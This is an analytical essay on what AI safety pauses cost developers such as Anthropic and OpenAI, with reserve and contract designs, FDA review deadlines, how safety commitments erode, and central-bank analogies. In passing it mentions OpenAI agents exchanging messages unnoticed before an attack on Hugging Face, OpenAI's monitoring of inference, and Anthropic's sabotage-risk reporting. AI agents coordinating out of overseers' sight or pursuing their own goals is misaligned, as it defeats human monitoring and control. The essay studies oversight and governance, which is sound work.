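Reviewers cost very little compared with the pauses they might order. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, one of its suppliers of computing power, about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day. One day's payment would cover fifty specialists for OpenAI's safety committee for five years. Anthropic would still owe SpaceX much of this money during a pause. Planning for such costs in advance lowers C, the loss from pausing as the decision-maker sees it, in the condition C ≤ H + qP.

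### What a pause costs a developer

Computing power is the largest expense. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to more than half of its $16.3 billion in revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the company's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and notes that Anthropic can't cancel most of them. The agreements include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft.

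Other totals are higher, partly because they include more. NDTV Profit, which counts equipment, puts the total above $600 billion, plus up to $150 billion in deals still under negotiation. thezvi puts it at roughly $800 billion. The SpaceX deal alone could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. If a two-week halt left all the SpaceX capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $1.4 billion. A real halt would probably waste less, because a company that stops training can use some of its chips to serve existing models to customers.

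A pause also delays revenue. About 80% of Anthropic's sales depend on how much customers use its models, and the company told investors that new models drive that use. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company as calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Halting a release slows sales growth but leaves existing sales in place, while the computing bills stay fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default.

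Large customers may leave if a model they were counting on doesn't arrive. Two customers accounted for $3.3 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, about a fifth of the total. If they spent equal amounts, losing one would cost Anthropic about $270 million a month.

Staff can lose money from a pause too, most obviously if their bonuses depend on a launch. Staff who own shares face similar pressure even without such bonuses. Dario Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, largely in stock and options, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

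The hardest cost to budget for is the loss in a company's value when it doesn't meet investors' expectations. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but thezvi reports that prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4% on the news. That would be $80 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that TheWrap gave as Anthropic's target. However, Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay in November, so investors don't always react badly to a pause.

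Anthropic's headline loss is a poor guide to what it could afford. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, partly because of the timing of payments, and the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

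### What Anthropic told investors about delays

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and it gives examples of restraint. It cites limiting customers' access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators. The second example is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, because it wanted the computing power for its research as well as its safety priorities.

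Anthropic also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee those calls will be right. It described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said the financial returns from that work were unclear. Wang and Soni report that the filing includes no figure for safety research spending, though Anthropic had earlier said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July.

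Anthropic's November delay shows that it would slow down on its own for at least six weeks, although thezvi concluded from its prospectus that it would not. But its warnings to investors don't include a budget for a delay.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

OpenAI gave no dollar total for the cost of its 2026 pause. The most useful figure it gave is an estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is the computation a model performs to produce output). If the monitored work used $500 million of inference a month, monitoring would add about $100 million a month. Monitoring would be a smaller share of OpenAI's whole computing budget, which also covers work the company doesn't monitor.

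Monitoring continues after training restarts, so it is a lasting cost of working more safely, and a developer should put it in the ordinary budget. A developer that counts monitoring as a cost of pausing will overestimate the cost of a pause and budget too little for normal training.

The halt delayed OpenAI's work, and in mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic did halt some tests and training environments that month, but OpenAI couldn't assume its rival would lose as much time.

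TheWrap reported that on 12 September Sam Altman said that because of the safety situation "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Waiting may have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because three weeks earlier the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was already looking at a listing in 2027.

A company that stays private doesn't have to explain a pause to public shareholders, but it also goes without the money from a share sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its sale, which could pay for a long halt, but it also gained investors who expect it to grow.

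### A reserve for a stated length of pause

Developers have tried some of the budget designs that could make a pause easier to accept, but no leading AI company is publicly known to have tried the others.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Reserve sized to a stated length of pause | Proposal |
| Computing contracts that allow safety delays | Proposal, though one contract let either side leave early |
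| Paused capacity reassigned to safety work | OpenAI tried a limited version in 2026 |
| Pay not tied to launch dates | Proposal |
| Review time in the schedule from the start | Partly tried, as OpenAI requires reviews before internal use and release |

A company's reserve for a pause has to replace the revenue it would lose and cover any extra spending. The reserve should not also include the usual computing and staff bills. The company owes those whether or not it pauses and had planned to pay them from revenue, so adding them would count the same money twice.

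This example uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and growth, but the other figures are invented. Suppose the company stops training and releasing new models for three months but keeps selling existing ones. Revenue would have grown another 45% in that quarter, but the pause cuts growth to 15%. Computing and staff bills stay the same, and the idle chips earn nothing.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Missing revenue: $16.8 billion × (45% − 15%) | $5.0 billion |
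| Refunds to customers expecting the new model | $0.5 billion |
| Extra testing and repairs | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $6.5 billion |

Revenue will still be below plan when the pause ends. If growth returns to 45% from the lower base, the next quarter will bring in $28.0 billion instead of $35.3 billion. Covering that shortfall too would raise the reserve to about $14 billion, or 11% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. This estimate is cautious because it covers lost profit as well as expenses. At an operating margin of 11%, about $2.7 billion of the first quarter's planned revenue would have been profit.

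If revenue stayed flat after the first quarter of a year-long pause, the company would take in about $77 billion over the year, against $185 billion if it had kept growing by 45% a quarter. Few companies could sustain that growth, and a paused company would cut its spending. Even so, the gap is $108 billion, so a reserve has to be for a stated length of time. For longer pauses, being able to reduce computing bills matters more than savings.

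The company also has to restrict what the reserve can pay for. If executives may spend unused money on more chips, a pause still uses money they could have spent on something else, and C barely falls. A trust could hold the money and release it only for pauses ordered by independent reviewers, with anything left after ten years going to safety research. Executives would then gain nothing by saving it. If they could order the pauses themselves, they might declare a convenient one to get at the money.

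thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%. Borrowing a full $14 billion reserve at that rate would cost about $1.2 billion a year, less any interest the reserve earned. The reserve would also not protect against a fall in the share price or a rival's lead.

### Contracts, idle capacity and pay

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that under the original terms of the deal, disclosed in May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and either company could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies have since expanded the deal.

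An exit like this helps only with a long halt, because at the May price Anthropic would owe up to $3.75 billion during the notice period and then lose the computers. SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI, had the same right to leave.

A better clause would let the developer postpone up to three months of capacity if independent reviewers ordered a halt, and add the same amount to the end of the contract. The supplier could rent the chips to others in the meantime. If it recovered 60% of the $9.3 billion that SpaceX's capacity will cost over three months, it would lose $3.7 billion. If the chance of such a halt were 10% each year, a fair price for the clause would be about $370 million a year, or 1% of the annual bill. The supplier would probably charge more, because several developers might pause at once and leave it with few customers for the chips.

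Contracts with customers could follow the same principle. A developer could promise access to its best approved model instead of a named model by a certain date. It would then owe fewer refunds if the new model were late.

Reassigning idle computers to safety work makes a pause less wasteful. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. But the company had paused partly because its research systems weren't secure enough, so safety researchers couldn't simply take over every idle machine.

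Safety teams may not have enough work ready to use the computing that a pause frees. If they used 6% of a company's research computing and a pause freed another 50%, they would have more than nine times their usual amount. To use it well, the company needs a queue of approved experiments before the pause begins.

Launch bonuses are one of the cheapest pressures to remove. If 200 employees each expect $100,000 when a model launches, guaranteeing those bonuses during a halt ordered by reviewers costs $20 million, most of which the company would have paid anyway. The guarantee removes a personal reason for employees to argue for an early release. Shares are harder to deal with because their value depends on the business, even if they vest on fixed dates instead of at launches. Making executives hold their shares for several years would at least give them a financial reason to worry about a disaster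 after the launch.

### Review deadlines at the US drug regulator

Scheduling a review can backfire if reviewers are penalised for taking longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has worked under such a schedule since 1992, when Congress let it collect substantial fees from drug companies in exchange for accepting targets for finishing its reviews. By 2008 the FDA had promised to decide 90% of new applications within 10 months, and company fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on these reviews that year.

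In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine linking drug approvals near a deadline to later safety problems. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn by companies or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA disputed the findings. Its records of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes her saying the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". The agency regarded the deadlines as guidelines that managers could miss.

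Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (roughly 13) had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (roughly 11). The correction lowered the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three, which is still large but rests on few cases. The FDA said it hadn't yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

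In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered more years and more kinds of safety problem than the earlier study. They found that FDA decisions clustered just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the agency's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials discuss the remaining risks and decide how to warn doctors.

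Difficult drugs could explain part of the pattern, since they may take longer to review and cause more problems later. Carpenter and colleagues used statistical matching to compare similar drugs, but acknowledge that observational data can't rule out every such explanation. They also point out that deadlines might do more good than harm if they bring useful drugs to patients sooner. A recent review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the finding as only a potential link.

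Their explanation of the incentive applies closely to AI. A missed deadline is obvious at once and may hurt an agency's budget, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and appears much later. A safety reviewer at an AI company faces the same incentive as a launch date approaches, because colleagues will notice a delay immediately but may not discover a missed danger for months.

The effect of a deadline therefore depends on what happens if the review panel misses it. Under the model clause described earlier, the halt continues if the panel can't rule out the danger in time. The panel may still feel pressure from executives, so the company shouldn't tie the panel's budget or its members' pay to meeting the deadline.

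The schedule should also allow more time than a review typically takes. Suppose half of all reviews finish within four weeks and 90% within eight. If the company allows only four weeks, reviewers will hold up half of its launches and get a reputation for being slow. Allowing eight weeks reduces the delays to one launch in ten. The company should wait until the review is over before announcing a launch date, because customers and investors will treat an announced date as a promise.

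## How commitments weaken over time, and what slows this

A company that pays its reviewers properly and gives them enough time can still weaken the commitment they are supposed to enforce. Sometimes it rewrites the text. It can also keep the text but lose the people and information that made the commitment work.

### Six ways a commitment loses force

Williams and Freund describe the first two examples in the table, and Not For Private Gain documents the other four.

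| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The text | Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026. |
| Narrower definitions | What the words cover | In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed a threshold based on automating an entry-level researcher's job and kept only a much higher one. |
| Friendly appointments | Who decides | In July 2026 OpenAI gave board seats to two men whose companies are important customers. |
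| Loss of information | What the overseers know | OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026, but nothing public shows that the safety committee heard about it before the attack on Hugging Face. |
| Loss of staff | Who can do the work | OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. |
| Missed updates | Whether the text still fits | By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, so it didn't reflect the company's new structure. |

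Outsiders can spot an amendment fairly easily, but a narrower definition may look like a technical correction. According to its version log, Anthropic found on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement. The change did not free Anthropic from reporting, because it had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports. But Anthropic no longer has to argue, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable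 level.

In April Anthropic clarified that the remaining threshold, AI doubling the rate of progress, refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy, but it ruled out the reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach, since researchers can become much more productive without AI capabilities advancing twice as fast overall.

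A missed update can be hard to prove. In its framework, OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year but to update it only if needed. If the text stays the same, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reviewed it and found no need for changes or skipped the review.

These routes can also reinforce one another. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. A similar cycle can occur inside a company. If experienced safety staff leave, the board learns less about the dangers and is more likely to approve a weaker policy.

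### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

The most careful study concerns eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

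The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches the companies' individual scores.

Companies did best on commitments that required little sacrifice. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. Scores for labelling AI-made images and sound were high partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

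Wang and colleagues measured disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it scored zero. The study also took a single snapshot, so it can't show whether compliance was improving or declining, or whether the promises changed what companies did. None of the eight commitments required a pause. If companies score 53% on promises this easy to keep, that is a poor sign for a harder one, such as a promise to pause.

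Research on the Seoul commitments has mostly graded what companies wrote. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was failing to specify the capability thresholds at which the company would pause development. Without those thresholds, a study of whether companies kept their commitments to pause would have had little to test.

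The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, a twice-yearly ranking that covers documents and behaviour. The latest edition assessed nine companies in six areas, using public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+ (2.66). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

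An overall grade is a poor way to detect the loss of one commitment, so anyone checking whether a promise to pause has survived has to track it separately. The index gave Anthropic 2.67 in December 2025, before the company dropped its promise to pause, and 2.66 afterwards. The criteria change somewhat between editions, but such a small fall suggests that new safety reports and other improvements can offset a serious retreat in the overall grade.

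The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits and has been fighting the White House in court over them.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argues that the ranking's method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. That is a fair complaint about some of the criteria, but publishing weights matters for a pause because a developer can't withdraw a model once anyone has been able to download it.

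### The November 2026 statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such systems could escape human control. It also alleges that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

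At least 80 people had signed by the first day, and six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts that can't cover every situation. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the organisers' more specific charges include that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and that it tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

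Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But Dario Amodei had replied to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode the month before. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the reply. In thezvi's summary, Amodei defended the new safety policy by saying the company needed flexibility. Calvin had also complained that Anthropic was the first developer to write a second, weaker framework for legal purposes, with no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended that framework on the same grounds.

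Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic had repeatedly given up money for safety. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists, and competitors use this to win customers. It had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic cares about more than revenue. But they don't rebut the charge about the pause, because Anthropic chose each of them at the time, and a commitment matters most when a company would prefer to choose differently.

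Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Both sides could be right, since in 2024 Anthropic had asked California to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, by removing some of the state's powers to act before any harm had occurred. The governor later vetoed that bill.

The word "quietly" is the least fair part of the statement. Anthropic announced the February rewrite, explained it at length and lists every version of the policy on its website. "Quietly" better describes the earlier years, when the escape clause was in a footnote.

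The number of people who signed the statement doesn't show how many want stricter commitments. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, notes that the signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and fears that Anthropic will use regulation to hold back its competitors. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly published models, thinks Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign.

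Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more serious allegation. He wrote that many safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it without risking their relationship with Anthropic or their future funding. In his view the company has "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". He named none of the groups, so nobody can check this, and some may have said they agreed only to decline politely. But a group that hopes for grants or access has the same reason to stay silent as an evaluator that hopes for repeat business, even if nobody threatens either of them.

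### Written and actual independence at central banks

Central banks have a longer record of keeping or losing their independence. A government facing an election may want low interest rates, even if they cause inflation later. Many countries therefore let a central bank set rates and limit the government's power over it by law. Researchers can compare the independence those laws grant with what happened in practice.

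Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 features, including how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor, who settles disputes over policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. They also counted how often the governor changed during that period.

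In industrial countries, greater legal independence for the central bank went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence was almost unrelated to inflation, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Argentina was the extreme case. Its law gave governors a four-year term, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and a new governor arrived about every 13 months on average.

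In Argentina, practice had diverged from central bank law without any amendment to the law. Cukierman and colleagues suggested that changing central bank governors more often than about once every four to five years (a turnover rate of 0.2 to 0.25 a year) is a warning sign, because governors who leave that fast may not outlast the politicians who appointed them.

The same count is easy to make for safety posts at AI companies. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023, and at least two of its heads had moved to other work by August 2026. That is about 0.7 a year, nearly three times the upper end of the warning range for central bankers. The comparison is rough because AI researchers change jobs far more often than central bankers. Companies could make it more useful by publishing how long each person held such a post and why they left.

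The evidence on central banks has three weaknesses. Governors can lose their jobs because of high inflation, so turnover may partly be a result of inflation, and Cukierman and colleagues found signs that each affects the other. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with strong opposition to inflation, especially from their banks, get both independent central banks and low inflation. If so, the law alone does less to lower inflation than it seems to. Low turnover is also an unreliable sign of independence, since a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades.

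This suggests that an AI company's pause clause depends on whether somebody with influence wants it enforced. Shareholders usually don't, so if a company copies the wording of a good commitment without creating an influential group that does, the commitment may go unenforced, as in Argentina.

### Rules that make weakening harder

**Notice before an amendment** gives employees, journalists and regulators time to object. It also makes weakening the policy less profitable. Suppose a company faces a six-month pause that would cost it 80, in the invented units used earlier. If an amendment takes effect only after three months' notice, the company must still pause for those three months, so it saves only 40. If the amendment also can't apply to a trigger that a model has already met, the company saves nothing on that pause. This second rule does more than a long notice period because it removes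 the temptation to change the policy to escape a pause that has already been triggered.

**Supermajority rules** let a minority block a change. On a seven-member board where five votes are needed to loosen a policy, any three directors can stop it. Anthropic's trust chooses three directors, so its appointees could protect an existing pause commitment even though they would be outvoted if they tried to create one. The rule must also cover its own repeal, or four directors could abolish it and then loosen the policy. A supermajority rule would add much less at OpenAI, where nearly the same people sit on both boards.

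**Published comparisons of versions** make small changes easy to see. Anthropic's version log links to marked-up texts for four of its updates, including the one that narrowed its security standard in a footnote. It has none for version 3.0, the most important update, though a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable. For a rewrite, a company should instead publish a table that puts each old promise beside its replacement, with a blank cell where nothing replaced it. Williams and Freund did much of this work for version 3.0, but readers shouldn't have to wait for volunteers to do it.

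**Requiring an outside party's consent** is the strongest of these rules if that party doesn't profit from the company's growth, but it also blocks good changes. If each outsider approves 30% of harmful amendments and 90% of useful ones, and two must consent independently, then 9% of harmful amendments and 81% of useful ones get through. Requiring a third outsider would cut these figures to about 3% and 73%. Two is probably a sensible number for removing a pause commitment but far too many for changing a test.

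**Scheduled reaffirmation** requires the board to vote at fixed intervals on whether to renew the commitment. Its effect depends largely on what happens if the board misses a vote. If the commitment lapses, directors can end it by doing nothing, and nobody has to defend the decision. If it stays in force and the company can't release a more capable model until the board votes, executives have a good reason to put the vote on the agenda. Missing OpenAI's yearly review has no such consequence, which may be why its framework became so out of date.

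**Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen** could let one executive raise a safeguard the same day, but require notice, a supermajority and outside consent to lower it. People may then avoid trying strict safeguards because they are so hard to remove. A company can prevent this by letting executives adopt trial rules that expire unless the board votes to make them permanent. People will also disagree about which changes count as loosening. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, increased the time between tests from three months to six. This looked like a weaker rule, but Anthropic said the shorter interval had produced rushed and poorer tests. The outside party whose consent is required should settle such disputes, since the company will nearly always describe a change as a clarification.

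These rules protect the text. They do little about lost staff or information, which is why the count of departures is worth publishing too.

### The case for flexibility

Anthropic changed its testing interval after its testing fell short in several ways. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay allowed better work. It also found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that nobody could reliably measure a safety margin the policy required. It concluded that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility". A rule that forced staff to meet the deadline with worse tests, or to report a margin they couldn't measure, would not have improved safety.

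People may also ignore a rule that is too rigid. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, governments had to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area, broke the limit for several years. The EU's finance ministers were responsible for enforcing the limit on their own governments. In November 2003 they declined to take the next step against France and Germany, and in 2005 they loosened the rules.

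Williams and Freund likewise preferred openly dropping a promise to keeping one that Anthropic wouldn't honour. Their view is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, given the promise it had. It is weaker as a general defence of flexible promises, because a company that expects to be forgiven for openly dropping its promises risks little by making ambitious ones.

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) showed that a government can do better by keeping the power to overrule its central bank, with a penalty for using it, than by giving up the power entirely. If the penalty is high enough, the government leaves the bank alone in ordinary times and can still respond to an extreme shock. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law worked this way. The government could replace the bank's goal of stable prices, but only by a public order that lasted no more than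 12 months at a time.

A pause commitment could include a similar override. The company would have to announce any use of it the same day, give its reasons, get an outside party's consent and let the override expire after 90 days. Executives could then deal with an emergency, such as needing a paused model to defend against an attack, without rewriting the policy.

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the central bank, because in a crisis the bank gives way just enough to avoid it. Reviewers at an AI company might soften their findings for the same reason, leaving no overrides on record. A large penalty for overriding reviewers also applies equally to a company in a real emergency and one acting out of greed. If a race makes continuing worth 120 to a company, a penalty of 100 won't stop it in either case. The outside party therefore has to judge the company's reasons and not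 merely witness them.

These safeguards would have made a difference to Anthropic's February rewrite, which took effect in the same month that the company first had Mythos-class models. There is no public evidence that one caused the other, and Anthropic held back the models' general release until June. But if its policy had barred amendments from applying to existing models, the old promise would have continued to cover Mythos, and Anthropic would have had to argue for the new policy based on models it hadn't yet built.
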